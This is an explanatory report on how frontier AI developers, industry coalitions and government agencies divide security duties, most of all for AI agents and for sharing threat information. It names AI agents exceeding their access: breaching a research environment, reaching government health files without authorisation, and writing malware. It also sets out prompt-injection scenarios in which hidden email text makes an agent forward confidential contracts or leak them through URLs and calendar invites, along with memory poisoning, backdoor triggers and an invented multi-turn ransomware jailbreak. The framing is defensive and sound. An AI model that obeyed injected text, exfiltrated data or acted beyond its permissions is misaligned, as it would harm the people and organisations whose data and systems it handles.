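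Apart from that publication, a bank could copy 24 of the 29 recommendations into its manual almost unchanged. The five about models are more specific, though encryption and backups are standard for any valuable file. The forum acknowledged that most of the brief draws on existing cybersecurity and promised more on AI-specific methods later. On RAND's scale, the recommendations run from SL1 to parts of SL3, such as an insider-threat programme. But they don't specify how many layers a firm needs or how few people should have access, so a firm at SL2 could truthfully claim to follow nearly all of them.

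### Two controls and the attacks they prevent

The forum recommends that two or more administrators cooperate on any task critical to security. Without this rule, an attacker who bribes one administrator or takes over his account can give himself access to the weight storage, export the decryption key and turn off the alarm that would report it. The rule makes the system hold each request until a second administrator approves it from her own account, which gives her a chance to ask why anyone needs the key. The attacker then has to corrupt or deceive both administrators.

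If an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of taking over each of a company's ten administrator accounts, he has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one, but only about a 9 per cent chance of getting two or more. This assumes that the ten chances are independent, which is optimistic. One flaw in the software on the administrators' laptops could expose all ten accounts, and a busy administrator may approve whatever a colleague sends. The rule also fails if an intruder avoids the approval system altogether, as the imagined OC4 team did by taking over the server that handled the weights.

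The brief also calls for logins that resist phishing. An attacker can defeat many second factors by sending an employee to a fake login page. The employee types in her password and the six-digit code from her phone, and the attacker's software passes both to the real site within seconds. A hardware security key prevents this because its response is tied to the web address in the browser, so the attacker gets nothing that the real site will accept.

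In the same recommendation, the forum tells firms to avoid permanent credentials. Programs also log in to other programs, often with a long string of characters that somebody has pasted into a file. If the file ends up on a public website, anyone who finds it can use the string until the company cancels it. A credential that expires after an hour would probably be useless by the time someone found it.

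This was still a practical problem in July 2026, when a group of AI agents combined several weaknesses to penetrate OpenAI's research infrastructure and another company's production systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) lists credentials leaked online among those weaknesses. Regardless of who leaked them, the forum had given its advice two years earlier, when OpenAI was a member.

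### What a security chief can decide

A frontier developer's CISO has a broad job. Jason Clinton became Anthropic's first CISO in April 2023 after more than a decade at Google. According to his speaker biography at Databricks, he guides strategy for compliance, physical security, security engineering, IT, and detecting and responding to attacks. He also promotes his department's work on Anthropic's safety framework.

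A security chief can probably decide which security keys employees carry, how quickly they install updates, and which outside firm tests the company's systems by attacking them. Most of the money for these measures comes from the security budget, and other departments barely notice them.

It is harder for a CISO to impose measures that slow research. If 200 researchers each request access to the weights three times a day, and each request waits ten minutes for a second approval, they lose a total of 100 hours a day, more than 12 people's working days. The head of research would want a say in such a rule, and might ask for exceptions or automatic approval of routine jobs. To isolate a model, the CISO would need the agreement of whoever runs the company's computers. The chief executive or the board would normally decide whether to delay a profitable release because its security isn't ready,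 or to turn away an investor.

The reporting line matters too. At Anthropic, chief technology officer Rahul Patil oversees security along with product, computing and infrastructure, according to Anthropic's announcement of his appointment. He can therefore settle disputes between security and product quickly, but he is also responsible for meeting growing customer demand, so he has reasons to favour either side.

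Practitioners agree on controls that their firms then adopt unevenly, largely because a security expert in a drafting meeting can support a sound rule without having to find the money for it or tell 200 researchers to wait. Loose wording also makes agreement easier, and the forum says its recommendations may not suit every firm in every situation.

The firms also differ in how easily they can follow the same rule. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run their own large data centres, while Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing and depend on their suppliers for physical security. Meta has released the weights of several models to the public, and encrypting its own copies of those weights does little to protect them.

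### A small circle that keeps changing jobs

The heads of security at rival developers often appear together in public. Two months before the FMF's brief came out, Matt Knight of OpenAI, Clinton of Anthropic and Vijay Bolina of Google DeepMind joined a host from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to discuss how language models were changing security (de la Garza, Knight and colleagues, 2024, *Securing the Black Box*).

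None of the three still holds the post he had then. Anthropic hired Vitaly Gudanets from Netflix as CISO and kept Clinton as his deputy. Hill reports in *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix* that Gudanets, like Clinton, had earlier spent more than a decade at Google. Bolina has left Google DeepMind for a company called Prometheus.

Knight joined OpenAI in 2020 as its first security employee. He left in January 2026, and in his farewell note he counted setting security standards for a new field among the most meaningful parts of the job, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI CISO Matt Knight steps down after over five years* (2026). Storyboard18 gives his title when he left as CISO, but Fordham University's *Fireside Chat* indicates that he had already moved to a job in charge of security products. By March 2026 Dane Stuckey was OpenAI's CISO, as the acknowledgements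 in the draft SL5 standard show.

These moves can spread good practice, because people take their methods with them. A new CISO may also inherit a joint recommendation that someone else negotiated and a budget that doesn't cover it.

Clinton and Knight spoke again at the 2025 RSA Conference, a large annual security meeting, with Sandra Joyce of Google. RSAC's *Shaping the Future of AI Security Through Collaboration* lists her as vice-president of Google Threat Intelligence, a unit that studies attackers, so she was not there as head of Google's own defences. The same page lists Clinton as deputy CISO, which may be his later title, since Nolan (2025) called him CISO that April in *AI employees with 'memories' and company passwords are a year away*.

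Conference Intel's *Shaping the Future of AI Security Through Collaboration*, an online summary with an AI-written review, reports that the panel thought defenders had the advantage but could soon lose it. The speakers wanted better measurement, more cooperation between sectors and more investment in AI security tools. Knight presented a curve on which AI capability doubled every ten months. The review notes a conflict of interest, since the speakers' employers were building the AI they discussed. It also wrongly calls all three speakers CISOs, so its finer details may be unreliable. Even if the summary is right, the panel agreed only on these general aims and not on any particular security control.

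In the interview with Nolan, Clinton said he expected AI "virtual employees", with their own memories and company passwords, to appear in workplaces within a year. The FMF had written its advice on insiders for human staff, and a virtual employee would need its own account, limits and monitoring. Practitioners had therefore noticed this gap in the common practices well before any joint document filled it.

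They also influence those documents informally. IT Revolution, a publisher and event organiser, invited about 60 people to spend three days writing guidance papers and had Clinton join them for a day.

### The 2026 field-wide agenda

A joint brief records what firms can agree on now, while *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) addresses what the whole field should do next. Its 12 authors come mainly from RAND and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. They include Bolina, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, and Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 report. None of them lists a frontier developer as an employer, though they thank unnamed people from the frontier laboratories for their insights.

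Gekker and colleagues first interviewed senior experts in AI, cybersecurity and governance. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then refined and scored the proposals at a workshop. Seven other experts judged how hard each proposal would be to carry out. The researchers ranked importance by average score. To assess cost-effectiveness, they combined importance with the effort required and how much others were already doing. Effort includes coordination and organisational difficulty as well as money.

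They then took the top ten from each ranking.

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | Hub for trusted security resources |
| 2 | Information and incident sharing | Specifications for top-level simulated attacks |
| 3 | Permissions for AI agents | Incident-response playbooks |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management for agents |
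| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Threat models of AI attacking its own host systems |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Information and incident sharing |
| 7 | Audits of AI companies and systems | Security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware for weights | Analysis of AI's effects on society |
| 9 | Mathematical proof of security properties | Standard terms |
| 10 | Risk management for agents | Government-backed staff vetting |

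Only two entries, information sharing and risk management for agents, appear in both columns, so there are 18 priorities in all. The experts rated shared standards and terms as good value, but neither made the top ten for importance. Most of the entries ranked above them in importance would need new hardware, new research or help from governments. This suggests that writing common practices is a cheap and useful start, but that the experts expect most of the security gains to come from other measures.

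Only 14 people did the ranking, so small differences between ranks may not be meaningful. Some authors also have a commercial interest in the results. Irregular, whose staff helped design the interviews and the workshop, sells simulated attacks and audits. Specifications for simulated attacks ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and audits ranked seventh for importance. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring agents. Gekker and colleagues disclose these interests at length and gave the disclosure to independent reviewers, who had to consider whether the method favoured the authors' employers. That helps, but it is still reasonable to trust the ranking more for practices in which no author has a commercial interest.

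The experts chose and ranked the priorities by scoring them, but individual authors wrote the detailed advice from their own knowledge, so it is expert opinion rather than a consensus of everyone who took part. The priorities still show how far concerns had moved since 2024. The FMF's brief doesn't mention agents, whereas four of the 18 priorities are about governing them. The authors warn that an agent with broad access combines the problems of an insider with the speed and scale of an outside attacker.

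### The Coalition for Secure AI

Developers also write guidance in a second, much larger group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which started in the month the FMF's brief came out. Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI among the founders. It also lists Cohere, a smaller model developer outside the FMF, as well as chip makers such as Intel and Nvidia and security companies such as Wiz. By its first anniversary, the coalition had more than 45 partner organisations, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles* (2025). Meta joined in February 2026 (OASIS Open, 2026), so all six FMF members have now taken part.

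CoSAI is an open-source project under OASIS Open, an international standards body, and accepts technical contributors from outside its sponsors. Its leaders have a different background from the FMF's directors. People from Google and Cisco chair the governing board, and people from IBM and Anthropic chair the technical committee, according to CoSAI. At the 2025 RSA Conference, two practitioners, Ian Brelinsky of OpenAI and Josiah Hagen of the security company Trend Micro, explained the coalition's emerging practices to nearly 300 people, CoSAI reports.

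CoSAI's output is more technical than the FMF's brief. It includes guidance on signing machine-learning files (CoSAI, 2026), which protects companies that receive a model from someone else. The developer adds a cryptographic signature to the file, and the customer's computer checks it before loading the model. The check fails if somebody swapped in a poisoned version along the way. Signing doesn't help if the tampering happened before the developer signed the file.

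Much of the newer work concerns agents. In 2025 the coalition published three design principles for them. According to CoSAI's news list, in January 2026 it released a list of threats to the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools and data, and in April a framework for agents' identities and access. The advice in an August 2026 article was for companies to treat an agent like an insider threat. The coalition has also written a framework for dividing responsibility between the companies involved in an AI product.

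CoSAI's stated mission is secure deployment of AI, and its members include many companies that buy or run models. These companies need to know whether a model file is genuine and what an agent may do. Far fewer need to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing unreleased weights, so CoSAI complements the FMF but doesn't replace it.

So many groups now write such guidance that they have started coordinating. In May 2026 CoSAI, NIST, two projects of the software-security foundation OWASP and several other organisations launched MOSAIC, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026). They hope to give companies clear, consistent advice in place of overlapping documents.

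### Whether a written floor helps

Critics can object that a document like the FMF's brief records only what every member already does. This is likely, because the forum drafted the brief by collecting existing practice and looking for consensus. It described the result as a baseline understanding of how firms currently approach security. A measure that only one company has adopted, or that one company opposes, is unlikely to be included.

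But the members were not already doing everything the FMF recommends. It recommends insider-threat programmes, which RAND found incomplete that same year. This weakens the objection, though it does not reflect well on the companies. The brief is not evidence of what members do, because it doesn't report which members follow which recommendations.

Defenders of such documents reply that a written minimum standard helps companies that had no part in writing it. A new developer with two security engineers gets a list of things to do without hiring an experienced security executive. A customer can turn the list into questions for a supplier, and a security chief can show the chief executive that competitors have endorsed a control the company still lacks.

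The reply is sound for a new firm, but less so for a buyer. A customer can get a clear yes or no by asking a supplier whether two administrators must approve access to the weights, but learns almost nothing from hearing that the supplier has "multiple layers" of security. Most of the 29 recommendations are closer to the second example. A buyer would get more from an independent audit under one of the standards the forum mentions, or from CoSAI's guidance on signatures, which a computer can check.

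OpenAI's response to the July 2026 incident partly supports both sides. Help Net Security lists network isolation, monitoring, patching and access controls among the core practices in which the company continues to invest. All four are in the FMF's brief, so the baseline was evidently worth writing down, but a leading member still had work to do on it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that "no company can do this alone" and asked other laboratories, security vendors and businesses to share findings, fixes and "practical playbooks".

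Minimum standards also need revision. In 2024 the forum accepted version 1.2 or later of TLS, the protocol that encrypts data in transit. In December 2026, in response to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to encryption that future quantum computers should not be able to break. It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later, according to Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). TLS 1.2 has no standard way to use the new methods, so the minimum in the brief is now too low for files that must stay secret for many years.

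Eight companies, including every FMF member except Meta, backed the government's call almost at once. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reproduces their statement, which names the algorithms that organisations should adopt. The statement is far more specific than most of the 2024 brief, probably because NIST had already chosen and published the standards. The companies urged everyone to switch as soon as possible, but the statement gives no date for completing their own switch.

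## Dividing security duties for AI agents

The FMF's 2024 baseline did not cover agents. It suited a split in which the developer secures the model and the deployer secures everything around it, such as accounts, networks and files. This split mostly works for a chatbot, because if a stranger's text causes the model to give a bad answer, a person still has to act on that answer before much goes wrong.

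An agent reads text from strangers and acts with the deployer's credentials, so a weakness in the developer's model can lead to unauthorized actions in the deployer's accounts. The most serious weakness is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text that it should only read. In a direct injection, the user types the malicious text. In an indirect one, an attacker hides it in a web page, document or email that the agent opens. The deployer usually can't retrain the model to ignore such text, and the developer doesn't know which of the deployer's files are confidential, so neither can solve the problem alone.

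Agents also weaken the deployer's ordinary defences. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) lists five common security assumptions that agents will probably break, including that a person makes the critical decisions, that users and software behave in expected patterns, and that logs are reliable. Security teams detect intruders partly by looking for unusual behaviour, which is harder when a legitimate agent may do the same job differently from one day to the next.

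### Who is supposed to do what

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from June, divides responsibility among five groups:

- **Developers** anticipate how people will use their models, help others build safeguards, and keep working on defences against prompt injection, tampering with an agent's memory, and unsafe use of tools.
- **Deployers** run the agent in a sandbox (a closed-off environment), give it the minimum access, check its inputs and outputs, watch for odd behaviour and, where appropriate, keep logs.
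- **Tool and harness providers** supply parts of the system. A harness is the software around a model that manages its prompts, memory and tools.
- **Third parties**, such as shops and websites that agents visit, may be able to detect what an agent has authority to do.
- **Users** decide what to use an agent for and which permissions to grant or withdraw.

The forum mostly describes what each group can do, and it defines tool and harness providers without giving them any duties. It wants security guidance to address each group according to the layers that group controls. But its own account of the layers mostly describes what developers have built, so deployers have to work out which parts they are responsible for.

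### The four layers

Only the developer controls the first layer, the model, unless it has released the weights. Some developers train their models to prioritize security. Some have also added an instruction hierarchy, which specifies what the model should do when text from a third party conflicts with its original instructions. These methods make a prompt injection less likely to work but don't stop every one, and an attacker can keep sending different emails until one succeeds.

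The next layer consists of guardrails and architecture. Some of these controls are deterministic, meaning they are fixed rules that no wording can change. They determine which folders the agent can open, which networks it can reach and whether data can leave. The deployer sets most of them, and the Frontier Model Forum considers established standards such as NIST's still relevant to them. Developers provide some of the controls. The Model Context Protocol, for example, lets users allow a tool for a single task, and some agents have a "logged out" mode in which they work without the user's credentials. The forum warns that the effectiveness of such controls depends on how well companies implement them.

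A design called CaMeL puts fixed rules inside the agent itself. It turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted language, and a separate interpreter runs the program while tracking where each piece of data came from. For example, if a user asks the agent to send tomorrow's agenda to a colleague, the agent can use text from an email in the agenda. If the email also contains instructions to add another recipient, the interpreter can reject the address because it came from an outsider. The agent may still pass on a false meeting time from the email, because the rules don't check whether the content is accurate.

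Other guardrails are probabilistic. These are mainly classifiers, which are models trained on known attacks to flag suspicious inputs, outputs or activity inside the main model. They leave the agent more freedom than strict rules do, but they miss some attacks, and the forum advises against relying on detection alone.

Responsibility for the harness is the easiest to lose track of, because different companies can control it. A developer that sells a finished assistant controls its harness, but a deployer can build one with a software kit or buy one from another company. Every action passes through the harness, so it is a good place for logs, checks and approvals. The firms' shared practices include marking outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions, and scanning the agent's reasoning for signs of injection. Some harnesses also stop the agent from automatically opening web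 addresses that aren't already publicly indexed. Without that rule, an attacker can steal text by getting the agent to open an address on the attacker's server with the text added to the end.

The harness also manages the agent's memory. An attacker who plants a false statement there can influence the agent long after the original email is gone. The forum makes developers responsible for dealing with memory poisoning, but a developer may not be able to see the memory in a harness that somebody else built.

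Outside suppliers run many of the tools, and the deployer or user chooses which ones to connect. A compromised tool can run malicious code and pass instructions to the model in its output. Some developers keep directories of vetted tools but let customers add their own. The forum suggests testing these added tools in a sandbox before giving them access to real data, which would usually be the deployer's job.

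Several problems remain open at every layer. The forum wants standard tests of how well agents resist attack and how reliable they are when not under attack, as well as ways to monitor agents without invading users' privacy. It is also interested in permissions that expire as soon as a task ends, but these are awkward for recurring jobs, such as the forum's example of an agent that updates a calendar from an inbox every day.

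### An agent for email and calendar

A company of 200 people might buy such an agent to sort email, answer routine messages and arrange meetings. The IT department would act for the company as deployer, and the employees would be the users. The table follows the forum's list of duties where the list makes clear who is responsible, and adds assignments where it does not.

| Protection | Who should provide it | What the others may wrongly assume |
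|---|---|---|
| A model trained to resist instructions hidden in email | Developer | The model never fails, so it can open anything |
| Marks on outside text and checks on what enters memory | Whoever supplies the harness | These come with the model |
| Access only to the mailbox and calendar of the employee who asked | Deployer | The agent will use only what it needs |
| A separate identity with short-lived credentials | Deployer | The employee's own login will do |
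| Messages only to approved addresses | Deployer | The model will notice a suspicious recipient |
| Logs the agent cannot edit | Deployer | The agent's own account of its work is accurate |
| Choice of tasks, approval of unusual messages, withdrawal of access | User | The user reads every request |

Suppose each party relies on the others to stop attacks. The developer has trained the model to resist injection and expects customers to restrict outgoing mail. The IT department has heard about that training, so it gives the agent one account that can write to every mailbox, which makes meetings easier to arrange. Each employee gets 40 approval requests a day and clicks "allow" out of habit. An outsider then sends an email with hidden text telling the agent to collect messages about a pending contract and forward them. The model obeys, the account has the necessary access, an employee approves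 the request, and the log shows an ordinary message from a trusted account.

The permissions in this example are realistic. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance by six agencies from five countries, gives two cases of excessive access very similar to this one: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

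A list of approved recipients would have stopped this theft even with every other protection missing. But an IT department that restricts email may overlook calendar invitations, which can also send text to outside guests. The attacker can tell the agent to invite him to a meeting and paste the contract into the description. The calendar's supplier probably knows best what an invitation can carry, but it belongs to the only group the forum gives no duties.

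### From the March letter to the June brief

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) had already written about agents in March, when it answered a January request for advice on securing them (Federal Register, 2026). The request came from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The forum named four concerns: harmful actions by agents, leaks of sensitive data, tampering with a model's training, and unsafe configuration. It called prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness". In June it used milder wording, describing research on the problem as still maturing, but its advice to keep fixed controls outside the model was just as cautious.

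The June brief also omits a danger the March letter warned about, that poisoned training data can plant a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears in an agent's ordinary input. The main attacks the brief covers are prompt injection, memory poisoning and compromised tools. A deployer can do little about poisoned training data, especially if it can't inspect the model, so guarding against it is one of the duties that most clearly belong to developers.

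By contrast, the letter to CAISI didn't divide duties. It identified significant gaps in guidance on how agents should get access to tools and how several agents should work together safely. The June brief partly fills the first gap but offers few controls for groups of agents.

### Where industry and government agree

In guidance that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, the six agencies agree with the forum on most of the engineering. Both recommend giving agents as little access as possible, using several layers of defence, and requiring human approval for actions that are hard to undo. NIST took a similar view in ten principles for agent identity it published in October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST says access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

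Government and industry also both have doubts about human approval. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August, compares the danger to an attack in which criminals send login requests until the victim accepts one. The employees of the post's imaginary company face 8,000 agent requests a day between them, and only one has to be malicious. The forum warns that approvals people click through may create an illusion of oversight. Approval is therefore more useful for a few rare actions, such as sending a file to a new outside address.

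The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, while the forum leaves deployers to weigh security against usefulness. Taken literally, the agencies' advice would rule out the imaginary company's agent, because business email contains a lot of sensitive material. Many companies will probably ignore that advice, since handling email is one of the more obvious uses for an agent. But the agencies are right that nobody can yet promise such an agent will resist a hostile message.

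The forum and NIST also disagree about agent identity. The forum lists it as an open problem because login standards such as OAuth 2.0 were designed for more predictable software. NIST thinks companies can already use those standards to give agents their own identities and narrow, short-lived credentials. NIST's position is stronger for an agent inside one company, where the IT department controls both the agent and the accounts. NIST acknowledges that identity is harder to handle when agents act for consumers, because a shop may be unable to tell an agent from the customer whose password it holds. According to Biometric Update, NIST also accepts that current standards don't fully meet all ten of its principles.

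The joint guidance is clearer than the forum's brief about which groups its advice is for. It addresses its advice on design mainly to developers, on development to developers and vendors, and on deployment and operation to vendors and operators. Since most of these sets of advice are addressed to two groups, each group could still leave a task to the other. But the agencies also tell organisations to define legal accountability and to specify who owns each risk, which the forum does not.

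In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten more voluntary practices, this time for incidents that occur while developers train or test agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga complains that the agencies' monitoring advice covers the model, harness, host computer and network but not the identities and access grants through which a deployed agent acts. He adds that the agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, so the email theft above would not count as an incident of this kind. His company has an interest in the subject, and the agencies wrote mainly for developers, but a deployer would still need to look elsewhere for advice on monitoring identities and access grants.

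### When every agent passes and the system fails

All this guidance could miss failures that arise between agents. Mallah (2026) makes this objection in *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a research and policy organisation concerned with large-scale AI risks. He argues that a framework that certifies components one by one can approve a system whose agents each follow the rules but cause harm together.

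This could happen even under one of the forum's own suggestions. The forum warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with outsiders, and it mentions a proposal that no agent should have all three. Suppose the imaginary company splits its agent into a reader that summarises outside email, an assistant that searches private files, and a sender that posts replies. Each agent complies with the proposal. But if the assistant trusts the reader's summaries and the sender trusts the assistant, an instruction hidden in an email can pass through all three and cause the sender to leak the contract.

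Mallah also worries about agents that share a model. If 200 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of obeying a particular malicious email, two will obey on average. If they fail independently, ten or more failures would be extremely rare. If they all react alike, usually none will obey, but all 200 will obey one such email in a hundred. An inspector who tested a single agent would measure the same 1 per cent failure rate in both cases.

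He cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an example of agents causing trouble without an attacker. By his account, its agents created a "religion", hired people outside normal channels and wrote new malware, though no designer had intended it. An open social network is very different from a company's mail system, so Moltbook is weak evidence of how often agents would cause such trouble in ordinary business.

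The layered approach deals fairly well with the hidden instruction. A list of approved recipients works whichever agent passes the message on, and CaMeL's data tracking would too if the company applied it to every handover. When agents share a model, narrow permissions reduce the damage each one can do but not the number that fail at once. The approach does little against agents that cause harm through a series of permitted actions, because no single layer has a rule to enforce.

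The government agencies largely accept Mallah's point. They say analyzing individual components is insufficient and recommend safety engineering methods that examine how a whole system can fail. Nichols and colleagues defend a method that studies the parts and their connections, which would catch the chain of three agents. They concede that the analysis needs a boundary, since nobody can include the entire environment or every agent that other people control.

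Mallah wants limits on how many new agents an agent can create, and monitors that watch the whole group and can shut it down without waiting for a person. However, a false alarm could trigger a shutdown that stops a company's email. He admits that nobody has a validated method for predicting or detecting unplanned coordination, so a certificate for the whole system would be hard to justify for now.

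Someone still has to monitor the agents. A deployer can see all the agents in its own company, while a developer may see similar behaviour across many customers who use its model. Mallah asks developers to flag usage that appears to come from large groups of agents. The forum's brief tells deployers to monitor for unusual behaviour but doesn't assign anyone to look across companies.

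## How rival firms exchange threat information

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats. A firm that learns how attackers got past a competitor's safeguards can include that attack in its own threat model as a known event rather than a guess.

### What the members agreed to share

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on the scope and legal protections of its information-sharing agreement, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published on 28 March 2025. As a simpler measure, the forum also helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on attackers.

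Under the agreement, members can share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data. They can also share information about threats, meaning attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission, including details of the attackers and the routes they use. The agreement also covers what the forum calls capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or act on its own.

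Capabilities are probably the hardest of these for competitors to discuss. Reporting a jailbreak is only embarrassing, but a developer that warns others about what its unreleased model can do also tells them how far ahead it is.

The members also limited what a recipient may do with the information. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, lists nine permitted uses.

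| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Profile attackers and add signs of their presence to its alarms |
| Safe development of models | Generate training examples that close a known safety gap |
| Incident response | Prepare countermeasures to a specific threat in advance |
| Model evaluations | Add an attack to its safety and security tests |
| Safeguards | Improve defences against known methods of attack |
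| Safety research | Study the problem and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Revise internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Improve systems that spot odd behaviour, intrusion or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Look for the same flaw in its own systems and fix it |

Rival firms exchange threat information for safety and security. A recipient may not use a warning to set prices, make its model more capable in general, or win customers from the firm that sent it. These limits can't remove every commercial benefit, because a model that resists jailbreaks is also easier to sell.

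The forum says it built legal and technical systems that let firms speak candidly while protecting their intellectual property and complying with antitrust law. It hasn't publicly explained how the technical part works, whether a firm can send a warning anonymously, or what happens to a firm that misuses one. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because attackers would want to steal a collection of working jailbreaks.

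The forum deliberately kept the scope narrow. It argues that a vague mandate can burden participants with information that matters little to their decisions, and that a narrow scope makes them more likely to keep taking part. A short list of serious risks also lets each firm send the people who build the defences. The forum says that existing channels for general AI problems don't handle these risks well. An ordinary software bug, such as one in a chatbot's payment page, can still go through the usual channels for software flaws.

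### From one firm's discovery to another's defence

The forum hasn't published an example of a warning and what it led to, so the following one is invented. Testers at a developer called Alder find that their model refuses to write ransomware when asked directly, but complies in 60 of 100 trials when the user spreads the request over a dozen innocent-looking coding questions.

Alder first decides whether the agreement covers a trick that gets its model to help with ransomware. The members had serious risks in mind, so the agreement would not cover a trick that only made the model swear, even though that would also bypass a safeguard. Ransomware is close enough to their concern about cyberattacks to qualify. Alder's staff remove customers' names and anything that would reveal how their own filters work, then send the prompts, a short explanation and the success rate to the other members over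 the forum's channel.

Safety engineers at Birch, another member, try the prompts on their own model and succeed in 35 of 100 trials. They can't copy Alder's fix because the two companies build their filters differently, so they generate 5,000 variations of the prompts and use most of them to train a classifier that reads the whole conversation rather than one message at a time. On the variations they held back for testing, the success rate falls to 3 in 100.

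Birch also searches its records and finds two accounts that used the same trick a month earlier. It closes the accounts and sends a description of the pattern back through the forum. Alder now knows that real attackers use a method it had seen only in its own tests, and can give the problem higher priority.

The exchange could fail at several points. Alder may wait until it has fixed its own model, because the warning would reveal a weakness to five competitors. Its lawyers may take three weeks to approve the message. Birch's engineers may already have 40 other warnings to deal with. The agreement is voluntary, so Alder could also withhold the warning without anyone knowing.

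The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* points out that an attack on one system will often work on others, so a responsible outside researcher who finds one may want to warn a dozen organisations. Filling in all their forms could take a day or more. The Frontier Model Forum's channel spares its members this work, but it isn't open to outside researchers.

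### What the forum reports about the first year

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, its first account of the results, reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum had also used the agreement to develop material on "dual-use" prompts, questions about biology or computer security that could come from a student or an attacker. This material includes advice on how models should answer such prompts, as well as sets of test questions. The forum considers some of what it develops too sensitive to release.

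In May the Frontier Model Forum called the first year's results promising and said the shared information had led to concrete improvements across the member firms. Neither account gives the number of warnings, names a flaw fixed because of one, or mentions any check from outside the forum. The claims are plausible, since engineers at six companies with similar products would have plenty of relevant information to share. But the accounts would read much the same if two firms had sent nearly all the warnings and the other four had mostly received them.

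The forum could publish a few figures without helping attackers. The number of firms that had sent at least one warning would show whether the exchange goes both ways, and the typical time firms take to change their defences after a warning would show whether it is fast enough to be useful.

The Frontier Model Forum has not announced that any outside company has joined its information exchange. In February it planned to try the exchange with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on this. *FMF Information Sharing*, the forum's standing page on the exchange, named no outside participant in June, and its list of publications showed no such announcement by 10 September. An outside firm may have joined privately. Based on the public record, however, a report of a jailbreak that works on every leading model would reach only six companies through this channel.

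### Sharing, reporting and response

In the May brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse with it. Information sharing is continuous, goes in several directions, and is meant for learning. In incident reporting, a company notifies a government body about a particular event, usually because a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, and is done mostly by the company's own engineers, lawyers and security staff. The forum presented the same distinction to officials and others at a workshop two days later, as the slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) show.

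If one of Alder's agents broke into a hospital's computers, Alder would shut the agent down (response), notify the authorities (reporting), and tell Birch how the agent had got out (sharing). If the agent had only tried the hospital's login page and failed, the law might not require a report, but Birch would still want to know. The forum thinks near misses like this are better shared voluntarily, because a duty to report every anomaly would overwhelm the authorities with trivial reports.

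It also warns against rules under which sharing triggers a duty to report. Suppose Alder had to file a formal report if it told Birch about the failed login. Alder's lawyers would advise its engineers to say nothing. Birch would then miss the warning, and the government would get no report, because nothing had been shared to trigger one.

This is a good argument for protecting what firms tell one another, but not for reducing their reporting duties. A law can require Alder to report the break-in whether or not it has told other firms, so Alder would gain nothing by staying silent in the forum. The forum accepts that some reporting is appropriate and asks for precise definitions, written with input from the companies that would have to report. Those companies include its own members, who have an obvious interest in keeping the list of reportable incidents short.

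Voluntary reporting can also be slow. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, admitted in October that the company should have been a lot faster. He said OpenAI would support reporting rules set through legislation or regulation.

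Lehane added that some governments want the company to do a deep analysis before contacting them, while others want to know at once. The forum also worries that setting a deadline too early produces unreliable reports. Sending a brief first notice and a full account later would solve most of this problem, and the Australians would have been told in August.

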